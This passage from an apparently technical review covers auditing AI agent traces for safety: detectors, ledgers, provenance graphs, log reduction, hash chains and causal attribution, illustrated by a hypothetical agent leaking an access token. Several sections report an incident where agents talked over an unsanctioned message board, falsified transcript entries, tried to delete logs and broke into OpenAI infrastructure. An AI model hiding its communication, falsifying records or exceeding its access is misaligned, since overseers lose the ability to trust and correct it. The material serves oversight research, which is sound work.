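The training labels mark each transcript as a whole as safe or unsafe, but don't identify the dangerous steps. Because compression loses detail, the reader keeps the original text and uses the latent tokens as a guide to it.

Hong and colleagues tested TRACE on three benchmarks. ASSEBench has 2,293 records of agents at work, many of them ambiguous. Pre-Ex-Bench consists of artificial plans into which its makers inserted risks, and R-Judge has 569 short records, averaging two or three turns. The baselines included the same model after ordinary training on safety labels (fine-tuning), AgentAuditor, which looks up safety guidelines before judging, and MAGE with a memory of 512 tokens. With one of the four underlying models, Qwen3-8B, the accuracies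 were:

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| AgentAuditor | 80.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| MAGE | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

TRACE was also the most accurate method with the other three models. In the table, its lead is large only on ASSEBench. The latent tokens contain information about the particular transcript. When Hong and colleagues replaced a transcript's latent tokens with those from another transcript with the same label and a similar length, accuracy on Pre-Ex-Bench fell from 92.1% to 82.5%.

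In the paper's most striking result, TRACE's safety rate on a benchmark called LongSafety fell only from 79% to 76% as the text grew from nothing to over 8,000 words, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. This supports waiting until the end to choose what to keep, but the test was unlike an agent trace. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each long web document with a risky request. Its safety rate is the share of cases in which a model answers safely both when the request comes before the document and when it comes after. It is unclear how that measure should apply to a detector.

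Hong and colleagues also split 200 of the documents into paragraphs and put the most relevant ones first, following a test that the benchmark's creators had designed to isolate the effect of length. This order is difficult for a running memory, which has to retain its first notes as less relevant text comes in, but it does not test whether a system can find a clue in the middle. Even the longest texts were short compared with agent traces. TRACE accepts at most 32,000 tokens of transcript, while many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions.

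On a further set of LongSafety cases, TRACE detected more of the unsafe ones than MAGE but still missed almost four in ten. Its recall was 61% for sparse evidence, 63% for delayed evidence and 61% for compositional evidence, compared with 50%, 36% and 33% for MAGE.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read the latent tokens, which is the biggest limitation for a reviewer. TRACE could flag the release as probably unsafe, but it couldn't show that an access token had leaked or which one to cancel. Its results also don't show that 16 latent tokens are enough to judge a transcript, because the reader always had the original text as well. A system like this could help choose which transcripts deserve attention, but reviewers would still need a summary in words.

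### Hard cases for the definition

A manager who has never heard of access tokens might read event 640 in full and still approve the release. The useless summary then passes the test, because it leads to the same bad decision as the trace. IFRS Practice Statement 2 avoids this problem by assuming that readers of financial statements have a reasonable knowledge of business and study the figures diligently. A safety summary needs a similar assumption, so d(T) should be the decision of a competent and careful reviewer. A summary for the manager may then have to add something the trace lacks, such as a note that anyone with this token can publish software in the company's name.

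*Information Satisfaction* (2026) found that automatic measures of summary quality agreed poorly with expert ratings of how well summaries served particular readers, so standard scores don't reliably measure whether a summary gives reviewers what they need.

Even experts can't list every harm in advance, which is partly why the Hugging Face investigators found the falsified records so late. One possible solution is to record facts first and decide later what counts as a violation. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one AI model turn each transcript into a ledger, a factual account of the agent's actions without any verdict. A second model then checked the ledger against rules the first had never seen, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned.

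The main version of the ledger had a target length of about 1,100 tokens, while the transcripts in the longest set had a median of 27,800. Across 900 transcripts and eight groups of rules, a model with the ledgers did at least as well as the same model with the full transcripts, and significantly better on four groups. Nagarajan and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a transcript that broke a rule got a higher suspicion score than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For the ban on emailing unmentioned people, the model scored 0.84 with the ledger and 0.59 with the full transcript. Ledgers also reduce token use when new rules keep arriving. Checking eight rules took about a fifth as many tokens with the ledger as with the full transcript, including the tokens used to write the ledger.

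But a larger model with the full transcripts did better than the ledgers on rules that required aggregate evidence, such as a count of orders or a total of payments. Ledgers also failed on long tool outputs, on rules about the content of messages, and where they did not record who had taken an action. In the release, a ledger might well record that the coder updated the shared notes but omit that the update contained a token. The test was also somewhat easier than detecting a truly unforeseen harm would be, because most of the rules concerned recipients, amounts and completed actions, which the ledgers were designed to record.

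Sometimes the trace doesn't contain enough information to show the danger. TRACE failed to flag an agent that raised an assembly line's speed from 5 to 8 because a user thought it was too slow. The benchmark counts this as unsafe, but the trace didn't include the line's maximum safe speed. TRACE also wrongly flagged an agent that, at the owner's request, had set a home alarm to switch off when the owner's phone joined the Wi-Fi.

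If the full trace leads to the wrong decision, a summary that leads to the same one is no help. The definition therefore has to include what the reviewer knows from elsewhere, K:

d(S, K) = d(T, K)

An engineer who knows the assembly line can judge "raised speed from 5 to 8" but not "adjusted machine settings". Similarly, the log of the release might give the address of the upload without showing that it is public. A reviewer who knows the company's servers would recognize the address as an outside one, but couldn't tell from "diagnostics uploaded" where the data went. Since reviewers have knowledge that a summarizer lacks, it should copy addresses, file names and amounts exactly as they appear in the log.

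## Provenance graphs and the record beneath them

The sentence missing from the release summary would have linked two events more than a thousand steps apart. Security investigators find such links with a provenance graph, which software builds from a computer's logs. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and its edges are logged events, such as a program reading a file. Each edge points in the direction information could have travelled. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system fast enough to analyze nearly a million events per second.

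### Tracing a leak back to its source

Hossain and colleagues credit the basic search to BackTracker, a research tool from 2003. An investigator starts from a symptom, such as a file that someone has changed, and the program looks for everything that could have contributed to it:

1. Put the symptom in the graph. Its cut-off is the earliest time at which the investigator knows that something was wrong.
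2. Read the log from the last event to the first.
3. If an event carried information into a node already in the graph, no later than that node's cut-off, add the event as an edge.
4. If the information came from a node that is not yet in the graph, add that node too, with the time of the event as its cut-off.

The cut-offs exclude information that arrived too late to matter. In the disk-space trace from the first section, a search back from the deletion keeps the version of `plan.txt` that agent B read, which recovers the link missing from the parent IDs, and drops A's later correction.

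Suppose a reviewer of the software release notices the public upload and traces it back. The table adds four ordinary events to the three from the original example and lists them in the order the program reads them. Event 1,871 produces two edges because the publisher took in the notes and then sent them out.

| Event | What happened | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,940 | Planner writes to the notes | Drops it, as the notes are not in the graph yet |
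| 1,871 | Publisher uploads a bundle containing the notes | Keeps it, and adds the publisher and the notes |
| 1,300 | Tester reads the notes | Drops it, as the tester is not in the graph |
| 905 | Coder reads a test report | Drops it, as the coder is not in the graph yet |
| 640 | Coder copies a token into the notes | Keeps it, and adds the coder with a cut-off of 640 |
| 212 | Coder opens the credentials file | Keeps it, and adds the file |
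| 30 | Planner gives the coder its task | Keeps it, and adds the planner with a cut-off of 30 |

The four remaining events include the whole path from the credentials file to the public address. The reviewer can then search forwards from the credentials file to see what else the token could have reached. This search brings back event 1,300 and shows that the tester may have the token too.

But the search has to start from a symptom, such as a known leak, and someone doing a routine review usually doesn't have one. Software could instead start a search from every risky action, such as each upload to an outside address. The results would depend on which actions somebody had thought to call risky, and if the rules treated diagnostics as routine, the software would never trace this upload.

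The first result may also be too large to read. On one machine that BackTracker's developers had left open to attack, the tool reduced a day's log of 1.2 million events to about 9,800. Filters then cut these to 28. Some filters were safe, such as one that hid files that nothing had changed during the period. Others ignored particular files, including one that made every login appear to depend on all earlier logins. Ignoring a file like that removes a lot of clutter but can also remove a step of the attack.

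### When almost everything is connected

Dependency explosion is the growth of a provenance graph until nearly everything in it seems to depend on nearly everything else. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) attributes it to long-lived programs and files. An email program that has been open all week may have read thousands of messages. When it saves an attachment, an ordinary system log doesn't show which message the attachment came from, so a graph built to include every possible source connects the file to all of them.

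The release has the same problem. Suppose the tester tells the publisher at event 1,850 that all tests have passed. The search then has to include the tester and everything it had read by that point. The coder and the planner had been sending it files and messages throughout, so the search also includes most of what they did. In the worst case, it keeps all 1,871 events up to the upload, or 94% of the log.

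One remedy splits a long-running program into units of work, often one pass through its main loop. If the email program handles one message per pass, the attachment depends only on the message handled in the same pass. Hossain and colleagues think this would be hard to deploy across a large organization with hundreds of applications, because it requires tracking each program in much finer detail than an operating system's log does.

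This remedy works when each pass is nearly independent of the last. It suits AI agents poorly because an agent usually starts each turn with the text of its earlier turns still in its context. A new sub-agent makes a better boundary. If it starts with only a short brief, anything it takes from its parent's history has to come through that brief or something else the two share, such as a file.

### Deleting log entries while keeping the trail

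Other methods shrink the log itself. Hossain and colleagues estimate that each computer produces gigabytes of audit data per day, which can reach a petabyte a year for a company with thousands of machines. Most of this data is repetitive, and several methods delete the repetition while trying to keep search results the same.

Garbage collection deletes events that concern only things that no longer exist, such as a temporary file that one program created, used and removed. *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* describes a method that merges events that add no new flow of information. Michael and colleagues call this method *causality-preserving reduction*. If a program writes to the same file twice and reads nothing in between, the second write is redundant.

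Hossain and colleagues go further with two methods whose guarantees they prove. The notation u → v@t means that information from node u could have reached node v by time t. Full dependence preservation guarantees that, for every pair of nodes and every time t, u → v@t holds in the reduced log exactly when it holds in the original. A backward search therefore finds the same nodes in both logs. A forward search from u does too, provided that it starts at the beginning of the log or at a moment when u gained a new ancestor, meaning a node whose information could reach u for the first time. They argue that other starting times are irrelevant, because a file or program can't become compromised until something new reaches it.

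Source dependence preservation gives the same guarantees only where u is a source, meaning a node with no incoming edges, such as a network connection or a file that existed before logging began. Both methods delete only reads, writes and loads, which typically make up over 95% of events. They keep every other event, including those that start programs or rename files.

Michael and colleagues designed LogApprox, which learns which files each program normally uses. It replaces groups of similar file names with a single pattern and then merges the repeats. The last column of the table gives the share of one large test log that each method removed when they tried it.

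| Method | What it keeps | What it may drop | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage collection | Events that affect anything still in existence | Events about deleted files and closed connections | 38% |
| Causality-preserving reduction | One event for each distinct flow of information | Repeats, including their number and timing | 23% |
| Full dependence preservation | Every node's ancestors at every time | Events that add no new ancestor | 85% |
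| Source dependence preservation | Every node's original sources at every time | Intermediate steps, and who took them | 91% |
| LogApprox | Unusual file use, and all program and network events | Exact names of files that fit a normal pattern | 65% |

Each of these omissions could matter in the release. Michael and colleagues warn that garbage collection may destroy evidence that data left a system, because network connections close soon after use. If the publisher deleted its bundle after the upload, garbage collection could remove both the bundle and the connection from the graph.

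Source dependence preservation could hide the coder's part. Suppose the planner and the coder had both read only the credentials file, and both then wrote to the notes, the planner first. The coder's write, event 640, would add no new source, so the method could delete it. A backward search from the upload would still reach the credentials file, but only through the planner. Full dependence preservation would keep the event, because the coder is a new ancestor of the notes.

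Michael and colleagues measured how much evidence such deletions removed by staging six attacks, marking the log entries from each, and counting how many distinctive attack events survived. Causality-preserving reduction and LogApprox kept all of them, and garbage collection kept 96 to 99%. The two methods from Hossain and colleagues kept 42 to 94% in four of the attacks and 7 to 17% in the other two.

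These results don't contradict the proofs, because the proofs concern which nodes a search finds, while the test counts events. If twenty writes connect the coder to the notes, one is enough for the search to find the coder, but an investigator may want to see the other nineteen. The test also has weaknesses. Michael and colleagues had to rebuild the older methods without the original code, and their measure uses causality-preserving reduction as its baseline, so that method was bound to get a perfect score.

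A more serious problem for AI agents is that the measure ignores any event that also occurs in normal work. Opening credentials, updating notes and uploading diagnostics are all normal for a software team, so a method could delete all three events of the leak without losing points.

System logs also usually omit the data that a program reads or writes, so two writes to the same file look identical. A trace of AI agents may include the text of each write, which can be very different. If the coder added build instructions to the notes at event 639 and the token at event 640, a method that kept only the first write would preserve the edge but delete the event containing the token. It is safer to apply these reductions to the graph and store the original events separately, so that a reviewer can look up the text behind any edge.

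### What an edge means when the node is a language model

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what AI agents do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues include prompts, tool calls, memories and messages in their graphs as well as files, and label each edge by where it came from. The table applies their three main labels to the release.

| Possible edge | Origin | How reliable it is |
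|---|---|---|
| The coder opened the credentials file | The software running the agent logged it | As reliable as the log |
| The planner's message made the publisher include the notes | A person or model inferred it later | A judgment that needs testing |
| The publisher wrote that it included the notes to help with debugging | The agent declared it | The weakest, as the stated reason may not be the real one |

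A log can show that one agent sent another a message, but not whether the message changed the outcome. Finding that out takes a counterfactual test, such as rerunning the step without the message.

The difficulty is greater with language models because a model's output can depend on anything in its context. Suppose an agent reads one new item before each of its n actions, and nothing leaves its context. A cautious graph then needs an edge from every item to every later action:

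possible edges = 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

For 1,000 actions, that makes 500,500 edges. Most of them will represent little or no influence, but a program that guesses which edges to delete may remove the one that mattered.

Exact copies are an exception. An access token is a long, distinctive string, so software can search the trace for it and find it in the credentials file, the notes and the public bundle. This works only while the text stays the same, and Wang and colleagues point out that agents paraphrase, summarize and combine what they read. If the coder had described a confidential plan in its own words, a search for the original wording would not find that description.

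The accuracy of a provenance graph is also hard to measure. The survey found no agreed method for agents' graphs, and none of the 25 entries in its benchmark catalog covers the whole path from evidence to final action. Two careful people could draw different graphs of the same run, for example if they disagree about whether a document the agent read but did not need counts as an influence. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting scores for logged and inferred edges separately, since people can check only the logged edges against the log and have to rely on judgment for the rest.

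### Influence that leaves no edge

The graph has no edge for information that travels through a channel nobody records. In the ExploitGym runs, a graph that included only the approved communication channels would have shown about 1,200 separate agents, each apparently deciding by itself to cheat or to attack Hugging Face. People could see the connections between the agents only after they found the message board.

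Wijk and colleagues report that agents exchanged information on the board, elsewhere in the same package store, and on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the investigators' copy of the board contained at least 95% of the unauthorized communication within the store, and the investigators' searches suggested that only a small minority took place outside the store. Both estimates cover only channels that had been found.

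Even on a channel with a full record, an edge may start from the wrong agent. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and one agent admitted to having posted as another by mistake. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but only 429 of about 63,000 messages are signed. The investigators compared the board with the transcripts, and by their last visit they could trace nearly any message to its author this way.

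### Whether the record is complete

All of these methods assume that the log contains the relevant events. Fei, Li and colleagues (2021) note that tracing can find a security breach only if the organization has stored comprehensive records over a long period. Even one missing event can break a path in the graph. If event 640 were missing from the release, a search from the upload would reach the notes but might never reach the coder or the credentials file.

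The longer a path is, the more likely it is that part of it is missing from the record. If each event has a 90% chance of being recorded, and the gaps are independent, a path of ten events is complete only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Real gaps are unlikely to be independent, since a crash tends to lose a run of neighboring events. This clustering leaves more paths complete, but the incomplete ones lose more events.

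Measuring a log's completeness is difficult because nobody has a list of what it left out. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a test system that records everything, then checking how much of that record the ordinary log contains. After a real incident, investigators need a second record to compare with the log. Wijk and colleagues used the message board, picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one.

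They estimated from this check that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity. The check also suggested that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of it. The difference is activity missing from transcripts they already had. Most transcripts seemed to lack a small amount, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had lost it, and an unknown share ended too early. With a sample of 100, chance alone could put the 90% figure off by about six percentage points. Because the sample came from the board, the check could not reveal actions unrelated to it.

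A summary based on a record like this should state the record's known gaps. If an agent's transcript ends early and the summary doesn't mention it, a reviewer could easily assume that the agent had stopped work.

### Whether anyone has changed it

Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. In these entries, the recorded command was not the one that ran. At least a dozen agents helped develop ways to falsify entries, and nearly a hundred tried them. All the cases the team found were small experiments and easy to spot. The team looked for subtler or larger ones and found none.

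Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that highly successful falsification might be impossible to detect from a transcript. They argue that agents capable of it would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind, and they saw nothing more sophisticated than the obvious experiments. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on searches by the same AI model that missed the falsified records the first time.

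These entries mean that even a logged edge in a provenance graph can be false. The best protection is to record events from somewhere the agents can't reach. BackTracker ran the monitored system inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and kept its recorder outside, so an intruder who controlled programs inside the virtual machine could not alter the log. Operators of AI agents can similarly compare the transcript with an independent record, such as the network traffic leaving an agent's environment.

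Many agents also wanted to edit or delete log entries. Wijk and colleagues found no case where one succeeded, but could not rule it out. According to OpenAI, agents later broke into its infrastructure between July 13 and 19. The copy of the message board dates from July 20, after the break-in. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have changed the board in any way that mattered, but they had no transcripts from the break-in to check.

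An append-only log is a common defense against later editing. Programs can add entries to it but can't change or remove old ones. That rule is only as strong as the system that enforces it, because an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's password, may be able to switch it off. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry e(i) gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

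h(i) = H(h(i − 1), H(e(i)))

If somebody changes event 640 in the release, h(640) changes, and so does every later fingerprint up to h(2,000). Anyone who saved the original h(2,000) can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches. The same check detects removed or reordered entries.

The saved copy has to be out of reach of anyone who might alter the log. A person or agent who controls every copy can change an entry and recalculate the whole chain, and the result will appear valid. Deleting the last hundred entries also leaves a valid chain, so the deletion can be detected only if someone outside holds a fingerprint more recent than the last remaining entry or knows how many entries there should be.

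A hash chain can show that log entries haven't changed since the recorder wrote them, but not that the recorder logged everything or logged it accurately. The falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face case would have passed the check because they were already false when recorded. The activity lost to resets would also have left the chain intact if it never reached the log.

To protect privacy, the company would probably want to remove the live token from its records, but deleting event 640 would break a simple chain. The formula above uses the fingerprint of each entry, so the company can delete the text, keep H(e(640)), and still verify the rest. A reviewer will then know that an entry is missing, though not what it contained. Wang and colleagues make the general point that fingerprints of the trace's structure might be enough to detect deletions without exposing private content, but that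 removing the content can also remove what an auditor needs to check.

Wang and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of agent-tracing systems, and none established that anyone could detect tampering with the traces. Their selection was not exhaustive, so systems that reveal tampering may exist. But with the ones they describe, whoever runs the agents could edit the record undetected. That may be acceptable for a company debugging its own software, but outside investigators have to take the company's word that the record is unaltered. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and Wijk and colleagues could report only that they had noticed no evidence to the contrary.

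## Finding which action caused the harm

A path in a provenance graph means that one event could have influenced another. Causation is a stronger claim: without the event, the outcome would have been different. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the version that courts use, the but-for test, in which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Causal attribution means finding the events in a trace that pass this test or a refinement of it. (The similar phrase "causal tracing" also names a method for studying the inside of a neural network.)

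In the software release, the outcome to explain is that a token became public.

| Event | What would have happened without it | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 30: planner gives the coder its task | The coder never starts | Yes |
| 212: coder opens the credentials file | The coder has no token to copy | Yes |
| 640: coder copies the token into the notes | The bundle contains no token | Yes |
| 1,300: tester reads the notes | The token still becomes public | No |
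| 1,850: tester reports that all tests passed | Depends on the publisher | Unclear |
| 1,871: publisher uploads the bundle | The notes stay inside the company | Yes |

A backward search through the graph keeps event 1,850, but the tester's message was a cause only if the publisher would have held back the diagnostics without it.

The counterfactual test also counts too many steps as causes, including the planner's ordinary instruction and the user's original request. Researchers therefore usually look for the *decisive error*, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, define as the earliest step whose correction could have turned failure into success. Here that is probably event 640, since a test really did need the credentials. But somebody has to judge that opening the file was reasonable and copying the token was not, which the counterfactual test can't do. *Error-Propagation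 Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that several steps in one failed run may meet the counterfactual criterion.

### When two agents upload the same bundle

Suppose the tester uploads the same bundle to a second public address at event 1,880. Either the publisher's upload or the tester's would have made the token public on its own, so by the but-for test neither caused the leak, although the coder's copying still counts as a cause. A summary that listed only but-for causes would mention the coder but omit both public addresses, which the reviewer needs to take the bundles down.

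Philosophers call this overdetermination. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl dealt with it in 2001 and 2005 by testing whether the outcome depends on each event under altered circumstances. If the tester had not uploaded anything, the leak would have depended on the publisher's upload, so that upload is a cause. The same reasoning makes the tester's upload a cause. Further conditions limit which alterations are allowed, so that irrelevant events aren't treated as causes.

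Under Halpern's stricter 2015 version, an analyst may hold other facts as they actually were but may not change them. The two uploads together are then a cause of the leak, because removing both prevents it. Each upload is only "part of a cause". Halpern's example is a forest fire after a dropped match and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough to start it.

These definitions give yes-or-no answers. For a number, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose

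degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. The leak already depends on the copying, so N is 0 and the coder's responsibility is 1. For each upload, one other change is needed, which gives 1/2.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit instead. The method adds the three events one at a time in every possible order and credits whichever one completes the leak. The copying completes the leak in four of the six orders, those in which at least one upload comes before it. Each upload completes the leak in one of the other two.

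| Event | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl 2001 and 2005 | Halpern 2015 | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder copies the token | Cause | Cause | Cause | 1 | 2/3 |
| Publisher uploads | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Tester uploads | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Shapley values add up to the total effect, which makes them convenient for ranking events, but using them to decide what to cut is risky. If the analyst adds the opening of the credentials file as a fourth event, the coder's two steps get 5/12 each and each upload drops from 1/6 to 1/12, even though the uploads themselves haven't changed. A summarizer that dropped every event below 10% would then omit both uploads.

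The order of the uploads can also matter. The publisher uploaded first, so the token was already public when the tester acted. Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Once the analysis includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions, and Billy's is not. Likewise, if the analysis includes which upload first exposed the token, only the publisher's upload counts as a cause. That correctly identifies who leaked the token, but a reviewer who took down only the publisher's bundle would leave the tester's online.

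None of these measures accounts for what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is roughly the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew before acting. Suppose the publisher had been the only uploader and had reason to think that one notes file in a hundred contains a secret. Its responsibility would be 1 and its blame 0.01. The difference matters when deciding whether the publisher is safe to use again, but not when cancelling a token.

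### Replaying, deleting and asking

The most direct way to test whether a step caused the harm is to change that step and run the agent again from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that can force a different action, replace a tool's reply, edit the agent's history or swap the model. Its basic operation just reruns the model's decision many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs.

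Rerunning a step also reruns everything after it, so replaying from an irrelevant early step may seem to prevent the leak only because the coder gets another chance not to copy the token. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference. Suppose the coder copies the token in only 20 of 100 reruns from event 640, but the leak happens in all 100 reruns from each later step. Shah would then pick event 640 as the last chance to prevent the leak. The decisive error is the earliest such step, so the two can be different events in the same run.

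Shah checked the tool on artificial models with known causes. In one, the bad outcome occurred only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third. They summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but real agents are much messier than these models.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule. An AI model proposes several corrected versions of a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. If a rerun would succeed by luck one time in five, an irrelevant step with five proposed corrections would have a 67% chance of counting as responsible.

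A cheaper method, leave-one-out, deletes one item from the agent's history and measures how much less probable its action becomes:

score = average log-probability of the action with the full history − the same average without the item

This avoids running any tools, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It can also fail when the harm is overdetermined. If two messages both told the publisher to include the notes, deleting one may change very little. Deleting the record of an event also doesn't undo the event, so the token is still in the notes after event 640 is removed from the coder's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such edits generally measure only the effect of what the agent was shown. Measuring the full effect requires restarting from a point before the event.

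The third method is to ask an AI model to read the trace and name the decisive step. It works on any trace, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that one can't tell from a finished transcript alone whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. In their example, from a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through replies from online services, but so did 84.6% of the labeled test cases, so the first figure doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous.

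### What breaks a replay

Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah attributes this to rounding that varies with how many requests the computer is processing together. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed reproduces its answers exactly.

The agent's surroundings can be random as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored each one five times, using a fixed script instead of a language model. The environment's tools failed at random. In the seeded version, the five copies from each point always matched one another, but when tools failed 20% of the time, the copies differed from the original run at 20 of the 24 points because the saved files left out the random number generator's current position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched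 the original. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have trusted a faulty replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often a restored run matches the original, and found no such figure for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

Replaying event 1,871 with real tools would also publish the token again. Shah uses imitation tools and leaves real side effects out of scope. But imitation tools have to respond to actions that no agent took in the original run, and the log has no responses to copy for those. Sometimes the model is no longer available, as in the Hugging Face case, where the investigators could not have replayed most of the transcripts on any budget.

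The computation required limits how many events an investigator can test. Testing all 2,000 events of the release with 100 reruns each would mean executing about 200 million events, the equivalent of 100,000 complete releases. If the investigator uses a provenance graph to test only the four events on the path from the planner's instruction to the upload, the reruns take about as much computation as 260 releases. That is still a lot for a routine check, but reasonable after a serious leak.

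### How often attribution finds the right step

Most of the evidence concerns models that read traces. The usual starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. According to Shah, the best method identified the exact step that caused the failure only about 14% of the time.

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, report newer scores from November. They reran ten earlier methods with current models and compared them with their own method, which works backward from the final result. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the result, then adds earlier steps linked to those by a handoff or by a distinctive number, name or quotation. It replaces repeated text with references and adds a short overview of the whole run. A model then reads this condensed trace and names a step as the cause.

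On the 184 runs in Who&When, the method of Luo and colleagues found the exact step 45 to 47% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 46% with the method and 28% when it simply read each whole trace and answered, so the newer model accounts for nearly half of the gain over 14%. The other two models scored only 10% and 17% by simply reading, so nearly all of their gain came from the method. These scores are somewhat generous because the models had the correct answer to each task, which an investigator often won't have.

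The decisive step is much harder to find in long runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures in which people had marked the earliest decisive step, a median of 48 steps before the end. Their best baseline found that step 13.2% of the time, and their own method found it 24.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues scored 22 to 24% on the same runs, but did not include Zhang and Feng's method in their comparison. Their guesses were off by 35 steps on average, and they named the responsible agent about half the time.

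*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to safety review. It contains 1,351 records, each labeled with the main cause of an agent's action. The action was unsafe in 532 of them. In the others, the agent did its task or refused a harmful request. AI models helped write the labels, and people reviewed them.

For unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the labeled cause first 54% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that adds the history piece by piece and tracks the rise in probability. Leave-one-out was right 85% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but 37% when anything came between them. The records averaged only 9 to 22 items, depending on the source, while the token in the release stayed in the notes for 1,231 events.

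Chen and colleagues also labeled the steps through which an attacker's influence spread and the steps that carried out the harm. The three steps that leave-one-out ranked highest included 64 to 90% of the steps that carried out the harm, but only 21 to 29% of those that spread the influence. A summary based on such scores would probably describe the agent's harmful actions better than how the attacker brought them about.

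In AgentForesight, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to catch errors while a run is still in progress. The model reads each new step and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm naming the decisive error. On runs held out from training, it located the exact step in 59.5% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.4% of good runs. The best general-purpose model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, located the step in 54.0% of failures but raised false alarms on 43.2% of good runs, so the small model's main advantage was fewer false alarms.

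On Who&When, the small model's accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Those percentages can't come from the same number of runs. They match 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests each score covers only the runs where that model raised an alarm. If so, the small model may have found no more errors than GPT-4.1.

The labels limit what these scores can show. If several steps meet the counterfactual criterion but the benchmark accepts only one, a model that names another gets no credit. *Who&When Pro* addresses this by replaying a successful run partway and then inserting a single error, which produced 12,326 failures with known origins. *AgenTracer* also uses replay and inserted faults to label its training data. These labels are more reliable, but inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

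A bigger problem for safety is that most of these benchmarks define failure as not completing the task. AgentForesight's "safe" runs are those that succeeded without a decisive error. In the release, the agents fixed the tests and published the software, so a method that starts from failed tasks would never have examined that run.

### Building a summary around causes

The case for organizing a summary by causes has four premises:

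1. The reviewer wants to undo a harm or stop it from happening again, and therefore needs to know what produced it.
2. The events that produced it are its causes.
3. There are few enough causes for a short summary to include them all.
4. Software can find them.

The first premise suits an investigation well, but it leaves out the effects of the upload. After the leak, the reviewer also has to know whether anyone used the token. The second premise holds under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, at least if being "part of a cause" counts, but it fails under the but-for test when there is more than one upload. The third premise depends on someone separating errors from the ordinary steps that made them possible.

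The fourth is the weakest. At 24% accuracy, a summary of a long run that named a single decisive step would be wrong about three times in four. A shortlist is much easier to defend. On LongRCA Bench, models given Luo and colleagues' shortened record found the exact step 22 to 24% of the time. With the full text and the same instructions, they found it 18 to 19% of the time and used more than twice as many tokens. So selecting by likely causal links can make a trace both shorter and more useful, even when the final guess is usually wrong.

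All of this assumes that a harm has occurred and somebody has noticed it. At event 1,870 of the release, the token is in the notes but the publisher hasn't uploaded them, so a reviewer looking at that point has no leak to explain. An investigator could run the release forward 100 times with imitation tools and count the leaks, but would first have to think of looking for leaks. Chen and colleagues' method helps because it starts from an unsafe action instead of a final outcome, but someone still has to identify the action as unsafe.

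Looking for the action that caused harm works even less well for failed attempts, which may have caused none. If a firewall had blocked the publisher's upload, the attempt would not have leaked the token. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to delete log entries may have changed nothing, but they reveal a great deal about what the agents might do next time. Similarly, Billy's throw was as accurate as Suzy's, so anyone trying to protect the next bottle should know about both. A safety summary therefore needs a separate list of dangerous attempts, whether or not they caused harm.

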